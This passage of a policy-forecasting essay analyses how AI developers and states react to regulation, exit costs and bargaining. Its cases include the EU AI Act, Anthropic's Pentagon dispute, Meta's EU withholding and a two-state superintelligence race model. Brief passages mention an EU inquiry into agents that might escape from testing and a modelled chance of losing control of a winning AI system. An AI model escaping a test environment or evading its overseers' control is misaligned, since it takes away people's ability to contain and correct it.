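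It isn't clear that the Act covers what happened, because the agents were being tested. Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), and some argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). A court might have to decide whether the Act applies.

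The procedure makes the timing of fines easier to predict. Before the Commission can fine a developer, it has to send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It hadn't opened proceedings by early December, so a fine before the end of March 2027 is very unlikely. The Commission could still impose one long after that, because the limitation period is five years and can start again whenever it takes a new step in the case.

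A deal is probably the most likely outcome. A developer can offer to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. For OpenAI and Anthropic, isolating tests better would be a small burden compared with a fine or a ban, and both have strong reasons to do it anyway. The Commission would get a result without a long court case over the meaning of "on the market". This forecast would look wrong if either company contested the Act's reach, which it might do if it feared the Commission would go on to supervise all its internal research.

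### Withholding a feature in China

China's rules on AI services that imitate human companions took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents, the characters users create for themselves or others.

Withholding the feature makes sense if it was expensive to supervise and earned little. A December 2025 draft of the rules would have required providers to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to have a person take over if a user talked about suicide. A company can build these safeguards into its own chatbot, but checking a huge number of characters invented by users would be much harder. Leaving China was not an option for either company, and defying the regulator would have put their far larger businesses at risk. Withholding the feature was therefore probably the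 cheapest lawful response, and a forecaster could have predicted it without knowing what either company thought of AI companions.

### Three American states

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, so states write most of the rules specifically for AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act cover the companies that build the most advanced models. Other state laws regulate a particular use of AI instead, such as Illinois's 2025 law on AI in therapy.

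| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, therapy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who is covered | Developers of the largest models; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, on similar terms | Anyone offering therapy in the state |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Don't let AI provide therapy or make treatment decisions by itself |
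| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $10,000 per violation |

These penalties are tiny for a frontier developer. A company with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in a million dollars about every nine minutes. Compliance also costs little, because the large developers already publish safety frameworks. They are likely to comply, and neither the Californian nor the New York law is likely to delay a release noticeably. A developer subject to both reporting deadlines will probably build one process around the shorter deadline.

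California's law requires large developers to follow their frameworks once they have published them. A developer can change its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose the framework promises four months of outside testing and a rival has just released a better model. The developer can't legally break the promise, but it can lawfully rewrite it with little effort. A forecaster should therefore watch for revisions to the framework, which may come shortly before a release that the old version would have delayed.

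In Illinois, the cheapest response for a general-purpose developer is to keep its chatbot from offering itself as a therapist. A company that sells only AI therapy can't do that and may have to leave the state, so the smallest penalty in the table can change a company's behaviour the most.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with Europe's binding rules.

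The five questions don't help a forecaster much with the accord. It has signatories and a date, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, and the cheapest lawful response is to do nothing.

The signatures themselves also say little about what the companies intend. Nvidia needs export licences from the government, and the others want its goodwill, so any of them would have found it expensive to turn the president down in public. Suppose that 95 percent of companies that meant to keep the promises would sign, and 90 percent of those that didn't. A forecaster who began with even odds that a company was sincere should move only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent, after seeing it sign. (These are illustrative figures.)

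Under the accord, the companies will probably appoint auditors and set up committees, because both steps are cheap and journalists can easily check them. They are much less likely to let an auditor delay a profitable model. The accord could gain some force indirectly if a publicly traded company repeats its promises in statements to investors, who can sue if those statements are false. It could also serve as a draft for a later law. Until something like that happens, we wouldn't change a release-date forecast because of the accord.

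### Why a company might ask for rules

Some developers actively support regulation. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 before California passed it. There are two well-known explanations for why a developer would support rules that may raise its costs.

A developer may want a common rule because, as in the race models, it would lose ground to rivals if it slowed down alone.

The other explanation comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. One of his examples was the truck weight limits that American states set in the 1930s. These were presented as protection for the roads, but they also benefited groups with political influence. They tended to be stricter where railways had more to lose from competition with trucks, and looser where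 many farmers owned trucks.

Fixed costs could have the same effect in AI. As an illustration, if compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03 percent of turnover from a developer with $60 billion and 10 percent from a challenger with $200 million. The large developer might therefore support the rule even if it made nobody safer.

The details of a rule can help distinguish between the explanations. California applies its main duties only above $500 million in revenue, which exempts small challengers from them and makes capture, Stigler's explanation, less convincing. The EU's extra duties depend on how capable and widely used a model is, so they also apply to a challenger with a powerful model and little income. Capture is more plausible there, although several small European companies signed the Code and evidently didn't find it too expensive to do so.

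xAI's partial signature fits the common-rule explanation slightly better. A newcomer worried only about costs should have rejected the safety chapter as well, since it applies to the most advanced models, including its own. xAI accepted the chapter that would also restrain its rivals and rejected the ones that do nothing to slow a race. But Elon Musk had been warning about AI for years before he founded xAI, and his own beliefs could explain the choice just as well.

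Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of digital policy, said in October 2026 that developers' warnings could be part of their marketing, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market, though competition makes it hard for one company to hold back alone.

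A company can have both of these motives, and a forecaster often doesn't need to separate them, because either would lead the company to support rules it already follows. The difference matters when a rule would limit the leading company's own research. The leader is likely to support such a rule only if it wants a common rule. If it wants protection from competitors, it is more likely to ask for licences, audits and paperwork that it can afford more easily than they can.

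## What firms can walk away from

As an illustration, suppose a new rule would cost any AI developer $500 million a year in one country. A developer that makes $2 billion a year there will pay, while one that makes $300 million would do better to leave. To predict what each will do, a forecaster needs to know what it would lose by leaving as well as the terms of the rule.

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept giving poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so few of those who remained pressed the railways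 to improve.

AI developers mostly respond to laws they dislike by voicing objections, such as through lobbying and public criticism. A government should take these objections more seriously if the developer could afford to leave.

### When a threat to leave changes the deal

An outside option is what an actor would receive if it broke off a negotiation and took its best alternative. Suppose a developer and a customer have 100 to divide and expect to split it evenly. The developer then gets an offer worth 30 from someone else. Economists often treated such an offer as a guaranteed minimum and split the remaining 70 evenly, which gives the developer 65.

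*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this method with an analysis of how the two sides would bargain. In that analysis, the developer already expects 50 and would lose 20 by leaving. The customer knows this, so the threat to leave isn't credible and the split stays at 50 each. If the other offer is worth 60, the developer would leave rather than accept 50, so the customer has to give it 60 and keeps 40. The older method would give the developer 80. In the experiment, the prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would use it performed well against the conventional prediction.

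The developer gets the larger of its expected share and its outside option, as long as the customer still prefers that deal to none. If the developer could get 60 elsewhere and the customer 50, they would have a total of 110 by separating and only 100 by agreeing, so the talks should fail even if both sides are reasonable.

In experiments where one player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, both players gradually demand more as their outside options improve, and a sense of fairness seems to guide them. Even a weak alternative might therefore win a developer slightly better terms.

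Being able to walk away can also hurt a firm. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values the product. A buyer who values it little can show this by responding slowly. If the seller might break off and sell elsewhere, responding slowly becomes a less useful signal. Buyers who value the product highly then no longer reliably accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

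Income that continues during a dispute affects bargaining differently from an outside option. Suppose the developer has other income that would be worth 30 to it if the dispute never ended, and that it would lose by making a deal. This income makes waiting less expensive, so the developer can hold out for 65, which is 30 plus half of the remaining 70. The older method gives the right answer here. A forecaster should therefore ask separately what a company would get by leaving and what it can keep earning during the dispute.

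### Four exits

| Exit from | Main cost | Speed | Can the company go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A market | Profit from its customers there | Days, for an online service | Usually, but some customers will have switched |
| A jurisdiction | Staff who won't move, legal and tax bills | Months or years | Yes, at the cost of a second move |
| A contract | Anything from a few months' fees to the full price | Depends on the notice period | Only if the other side still wants the deal |
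| The race | Most future sales, and computing power already ordered | Training can stop in a day, but contracts last for years | With difficulty, because rivals keep improving |

A company that moves its head office out of the European Union must still follow the EU's AI rules if it sells there. Leaving a jurisdiction is therefore different from leaving a market, though people often confuse the two.

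Contracts vary the most in how easily firms can walk away from them. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. If it buys less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement. If Anthropic used $40 billion of capacity and wanted no more, it would still owe $70 billion.

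Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI is much easier to leave. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore have avoided about three years of payments by paying three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. The rent has since more than doubled, so the cost of leaving has risen too.

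Anthropic could move its work to another supplier more easily than it could end its payments. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells Claude through all three of the largest cloud platforms. But Mint reports that those platforms brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so a dispute with one of them over computing power could also reduce its sales.

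Leaving would cost Anthropic's customers much less. Kahn reports that in June 2026 they were under contract for about $10.8 billion of services not yet delivered. That is just over 1 percent of what Anthropic has since committed to spend. The company has been offering businesses discounts to give up the option of leaving, by signing multi-year deals with minimum payments they can't cancel.

### OpenAI and Meta in Europe

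In May 2023, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The outside-option principle would have predicted the retraction. By leaving, OpenAI would have lost its customers across Europe to Google and others to avoid rules that were not yet final and that it could still influence. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had already lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk" by default. The final Act does not treat them that way. OpenAI achieved more by lobbying than it could have by leaving, though it wasn't solely responsible for the result, since other companies and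 several governments also wanted lighter rules.

Meta carried out its threat to withhold models from the EU. In July 2024 it blamed unpredictable regulation and said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, there. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions but let them use the text-only ones. The Llama 4 licence, published in April 2025, contained a similar exclusion.

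This exit cost Meta almost no sales because it gave the models away, and its European advertising business carried on as before. Meta could also reverse the decision by changing a few lines of a licence.

It is less clear whether Meta gained anything. Its main complaint was about the rules on using Europeans' posts as training data, and in May 2025 it began training on public posts. European privacy regulators had by then clarified how the law applied to AI models, but they would probably have had to do that anyway.

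OpenAI threatened to give up all its European sales, while Meta held back a free product. A forecaster who knew only that both companies disliked European regulation would have treated the two threats alike.

### OpenAI in California

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure so that investors could hold ordinary shares in its business, which a nonprofit controlled. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop it. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that about $19 billion of funding depended on the change, and that executives had discussed moving the company out of California if the state blocked the restructuring. OpenAI denied that it planned to leave.

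Leaving California would have been a poor alternative for OpenAI. Many of its researchers live around San Francisco and could easily find work with a rival. Moving also would not have ended California's claim to protect charitable assets built up there. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained promises about safety and the nonprofit's control.

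California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI had also committed to stay in the state. Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave. California would not have needed the commitment to stay if it had been certain OpenAI would do so. Bonta may have thought there was a small chance of a move, or wanted a popular concession that OpenAI could make without giving anything up. Either way, there is only weak evidence that the option to leave won OpenAI better terms.

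### Manus in Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research and coding with little supervision. A Chinese start-up, rather than a frontier developer, built it on other companies' models, including Claude. After it became popular in March 2025, the company raised money from the American investment firm Benchmark, moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut most of its staff in China. In Singapore it had easier access to American investors and models, and it had little business in China to lose.

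In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. In April China's planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the companies to undo it.

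Manus had left China in the sense that it had a foreign head office, investors and customers, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its engineers had developed the technology in China. A forecaster who looked only at where the company was registered would have underestimated China's power over the sale.

The Chinese response also makes the same exit riskier for the next company. Before January 2026, a Chinese founder might have expected that moving to Singapore would make it possible to sell to an American buyer. Since then, founders have had to allow for a travel ban and a cancelled sale, so fewer start-ups will probably try to leave this way, or they will leave earlier, before they have anything valuable to take.

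### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic said in 2024 that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the US government's classified networks, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. In the negotiations that followed, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

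MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries. Military contractors would have to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

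Both Anthropic and the Pentagon had alternatives. By May, the Pentagon had agreed terms for classified work with xAI, Google and six other technology companies. But replacing Claude took time. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a report that in late March the military was still using Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran.

#### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million in one year, it would have added only about 4 percent to that. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $200 million in just over a day. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that all its government contracts together bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue.

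The contract was only part of the cost, however, because a defence manufacturer that used Claude in its offices might also drop it to be safe. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that in February Anthropic saw a one in three chance of a designation that would cost it $3 billion. Its expected loss from refusing would then have been $1.2 billion, including the $200 million contract, or about a quarter of its 2025 revenue. That is a lot for a company to risk over two clauses, although Anthropic was growing fast enough to expect to absorb the loss.

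In June, the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. It isn't clear whether the restrictions were connected to the Pentagon dispute.

The refusal may also have brought in business. Harris and Cho mention a surge in public use of Claude after the government acted. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, so whatever the company lost, the dispute didn't threaten its survival.

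#### Principle or a cheap exit?

The low cost of leaving does not fully explain the refusal. Google had a contract of the same size, and $200 million mattered even less to it because it had far more revenue, yet it agreed to classified work. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of Trump's order and said that it kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

Anthropic's rivals may have had more to lose elsewhere. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which told investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business. Google has many businesses that an angry administration could harm, and it has fought two federal antitrust cases. Anthropic had almost no other government revenue to protect. These differences can explain part of the pattern without reference to principle.

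These constraints explain less of what happened after 27 February. By then Anthropic stood to lose far more than one contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms, and it still did not accept them. A company that had refused only because it had little to lose would probably have sought a deal. Anthropic might have expected to win in court, or feared that giving in would drive away staff and customers. Still, the simplest explanation is that its leaders meant what they said about surveillance and weapons.

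Anthropic's legal form also gave them room to act on those views. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Shareholders in an ordinary company could have complained more easily that the board was wasting their money.

Principle therefore better explains Anthropic's refusal, but the company could act on principle because refusing cost it little. Nobody knows what it would have done if the Pentagon had supplied a third of its revenue. A forecaster should expect Anthropic to refuse similar terms again when the expected loss is a few percent of revenue, but be much less confident when the loss would be large enough to affect its competitive position.

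#### The litigation

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic won four of its five claims. Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising the government.

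The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but wrote that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

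Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to create risks for everyone involved. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks that a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

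The result will affect what other developers can walk away from. If Anthropic wins, a company that refuses military terms should risk little more than the contract itself. If the ruling stands, it also risks losing customers who work for the Pentagon. Developers with many such customers should then be less willing to refuse, whatever their leaders think of autonomous weapons.

Anthropic seems to have lost one large government customer but kept its access to most of the others. On 27 October the company announced a deal that gives federal, state and local agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude, with no minimum spending. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's unverified claim that weekly use of its government product has grown about eightfold since February.

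### Leaving the race

A developer that leaves the race stops trying to build models at or near the frontier. It could keep selling its existing models, and its profits might rise at first. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

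The losses come later, as customers move to better models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites the company's warning that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models. Anthropic would still have to pay for computing power it ordered for a much larger business. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of these commitments, about half the total, falls before the end of 2030.

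A rough calculation shows how hard it would be to get out. Suppose Anthropic stops developing models now. It sells $34 billion of services in the next six months, the same rate as in the third quarter, and sales then halve every six months. Its sales from now on would total about $68 billion, or $55 billion after marketing and its partners' cut. With the roughly $132 billion it had in hand and the $79 billion from its share sale, it would have $266 billion.

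About 80 percent of an earlier, smaller total either could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use. If the same proportion applies to the $451.6 billion, Anthropic would owe $361 billion by the end of 2030 and would be $95 billion short before paying any wages. To fill the gap, it would have to rent out the unwanted capacity for at least 26 cents per dollar of cost, assuming its contracts allow this. If it also had to cover the payments after 2030, it would need about 63 cents.

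Renting out capacity is realistic when computing power is scarce. In May 2026, SpaceX rented part of its data centres to Anthropic while still training its own Grok models. But the price depends on why the developer is leaving. If it leaves because it thinks the race is too dangerous, while customers still want AI, others will take over its chips, but hardly anyone will want them if it leaves because demand has collapsed.

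Suppliers might also accept less than a contract promises. The Decoder reports that Oracle's shares fell 45 percent in the months after it announced a $300 billion contract with OpenAI. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would probably prefer a smaller contract to years of lawsuits against a bankrupt customer. Leaving these contracts would therefore cost less than their announced value.

Shareholders would lose the most if Anthropic stopped doing frontier research. Adevărul reported that the company was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, and nearly all of that value depends on future growth. Employees own shares too, and many would leave for rivals. If Anthropic's leaders changed their minds a year later, they would need to hire a new research team and catch up with other developers.

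This helps explain why a company can refuse the Pentagon but be unwilling to slow down alone. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. The same people run the company in both cases, but refusing military terms risked a small part of its sales, while falling behind would risk most of them.

Smaller developers have quit frontier development by letting a larger company take over their staff. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 to build frontier models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired its founders and most of its employees and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Hardly any company could now rescue Anthropic or OpenAI this way, and competition authorities would probably object if one tried.

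### What Google has

Google could stop training frontier models and still earn money from search advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. It could also buy the AI it needed from another company, as Apple does. In January 2026, Apple agreed to use Google's Gemini models in a new version of its assistant, Siri.

Google would keep earning money from the AI race even if it dropped out. It designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $111 billion on its cloud services. Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it would benefit if Anthropic took some of Google's customers.

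Epoch AI explains that investors are more willing to finance chips for Anthropic when Google and the chipmaker Broadcom agree to absorb some of the losses if Anthropic stops paying, because both companies have longer histories and more varied sources of cash than Anthropic does. Google would therefore bear part of the cost if Anthropic stopped competing in frontier AI.

Google would lose less than Anthropic by leaving the frontier AI market, but it would still lose a lot. If people start asking a rival's chatbot instead of using a search engine, Google could lose the advertising income that makes its position comfortable. Buying models from that rival would leave Google dependent on a competitor for its main product. By the outside-option principle, Google's other businesses give it no extra bargaining power over a rule on frontier AI unless it would rather stop selling frontier models than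 obey the rule.

Google can miss a release, or keep a model out of one market for six months, and pay for the delay from advertising. A specialist AI developer that relies on its newest model to attract customers and investors can't delay as long. When both face the same expensive rule, Google is more likely to delay a product, and the specialist is more likely to comply quickly or ask for an exemption. If money runs short, the specialist will probably sell shares, renegotiate its contracts and cut prices on older models before it stops training new ones.

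## What states can and cannot leave

Governments determined many of the consequences described in the previous section. The Pentagon decided how much Anthropic would lose by refusing, and China decided that the founders of Manus hadn't really left China. Predicting what a developer will do therefore usually requires predicting what a government will do, and it would help if the same method worked for both.

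### States as firms in a market

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz compared states with firms in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Firms that each pursue their own interest create a market that none of them designed or can escape. Waltz argued that states create an international system in the same way. No higher authority protects them, so each has to look after its own security. States that do this badly suffer, and the others copy those that do it well. A state's position should therefore explain much of its conduct, whatever its leaders believe.

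In Alchian's version of this argument, travellers on the wrong road ran out of petrol. States are hardly ever eliminated in this way, as Waltz knew. He asked whether a group of countries or a group of large companies was more likely to survive another century, and said he would bet on the countries, perhaps even on Uganda.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) shows how weak selection among states has become. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, but states have rarely disappeared since 1945, which Fazal attributes largely to a norm against conquest that the United States supported. Location also mattered a great deal, and the states most likely to die were buffers between two rivals, such as Poland in the eighteenth century. Bankruptcy removes firms whose costs are too high, so the survivors tend to have low costs. Survival tells us much less about how states behave, because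 conquest removed many of them for their location.

The United States or China could keep a bad AI policy for years and would probably survive it, though with slower growth or a weaker army. But neither country can change its location. Taiwan will be about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland whoever governs it, and a forecaster can rely on that distance more than on any company's cash balance.

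### Leaving an agreement

States can leave agreements, however. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted a little over 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. That is fewer than three withdrawals per ten agreements over almost 60 years, even though each agreement had several members that could have left. States mostly stay, but they leave too often for anyone to assume that membership is permanent.

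Many treaties include a withdrawal clause, which sets a notice period and sometimes an obligation to give reasons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2003. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and left the following June. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the UN replied that it couldn't.

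Helfer argues that an easy exit makes governments more willing to join a treaty and accept strict terms, because they can leave if it turns out badly. It also makes every member's promise less reliable, and it lets an unhappy member threaten to leave when it wants better terms.

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, with six months' notice to leave, detecting violations would matter more than the withdrawal clause. A government that gave notice would gain almost no head start, because it would have to respect the limit for six more months while its rival also got ready to resume. Cheating would give a government a lead until someone noticed, much as it does for a secretly racing firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

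Detection is also the hard part. Aditya Sinha, in an opinion article for The New Indian Express, points out that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

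### What business can withhold from a government

Companies limit what governments do even without moving abroad. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that governments depend on private investment but can't order firms to invest. If a reform makes investment less profitable, firms invest less, people lose their jobs, and voters blame the government. Nobody has to organise this or even make a threat. Lindblom called the market a prison because the punishment is automatic, and the fear of it stops many reforms before anyone proposes them.

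President Trump has described his position in nearly these terms. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules on AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined the argument mathematically in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) and found that whether it holds depends on how a government designs and times its policy. Suppose the owner of a firm has 100 in profit and can earn 10 percent by reinvesting it. The government taxes profit that owners take out at 40 percent, but does not tax profit they reinvest. She can take out 100 now and keep 60, or reinvest it, take out 110 next year and keep 66. Reinvesting still earns her 10 percent, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

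Now suppose the government announces the tax today but starts collecting it next year. She can have 100 now or 66 later, so she takes the money out. Investment falls while people wait for the policy, even though the policy would do no such harm once it was in force. (These figures are illustrative too.)

The same reasoning suggests that developers will rush to train or buy before a limit they can see coming. The American rule on foreign data centres left little time for that, because it took effect three days after the Commerce Department announced it on 16 November, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

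The owner in this example can't take her money abroad. If she could, the government would have less freedom unless it stopped her. States can restrict such moves by reviewing foreign takeovers, stopping people from travelling, and refusing export licences. China used the first two on Manus. The November rule exempts companies based in the United States from its licence requirement, which steers business towards firms that the US government can supervise.

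Frontier developers are less mobile than most software companies because their data centres can't move and their chips need licences. Their power over governments comes more from their ability to withhold investment and from their access to politicians. Sinha writes that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI stopped a proposed industry self-regulatory body in August with three phone calls to Trump. They argued that it would entrench the three leading developers. If this account is right, some of the largest companies blocked what other large companies wanted, so a forecaster can't treat "business" as having a single interest.

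### A race between two states

A government that could ignore its companies would still face a rival state. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that are trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. It concludes that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Most of its authors work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The conclusion suits that campaign, but readers can check the algebra behind it.

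Each state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both. A pausing state takes no such risk but is less likely to win. Four parameters determine what each state should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W.
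- The cost of losing control, C, uses the same scale and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers doubts about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. The higher it is, the less a lead counts.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, its odds are about 4.5 times as high.

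Comparing the expected payoffs gives the cost of catastrophe above which the leader should pause. If its rival is pausing, the condition is:

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

If its rival is racing, it is:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

The laggard's conditions are the same, with P in place of 1 − P. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold in the first condition is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. Either state will join the other in a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The threshold in the second condition, at which a state should pause even if its rival races, is 8.9.

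Roussel and colleagues name the four possible results. Both states race in "Preemption" and both pause in "Safe Harmony". In "Trust", a shared pause and a shared race are both stable, as they are for companies in the middle range of danger. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. The formulas give these ranges for C, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Preemption | Subversion | Trust | Safe Harmony |
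|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.6 | never | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| 73% | below 2.8 | never | 2.8 to 4.3 | above 4.3 |
| 88% | below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6 | never | above 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. As the lead grows, the lowest cost (C) at which both can hold to a pause rises from 1.6 to 2.8 and then to 3.6. Lowering the stakes (W) makes a pause easier to hold in every row. With W at 0.7, two equal states can hold a pause once C reaches 0.8.

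A "pause" in this model is closer to slow and careful development than to a moratorium, since in the bottom row a leader that pauses while its rival races still wins 62 percent of the time. A government that had to stop training altogether would be much harder to persuade. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure, well above the common survey median of roughly 5 percent for extinction, because they include other disasters such as a permanent loss of control.

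They acknowledge that the states in their model move only once and have no domestic politics. In an earlier model, *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), knowledge grows partly by chance, so a laggard can overtake the leader during the race.

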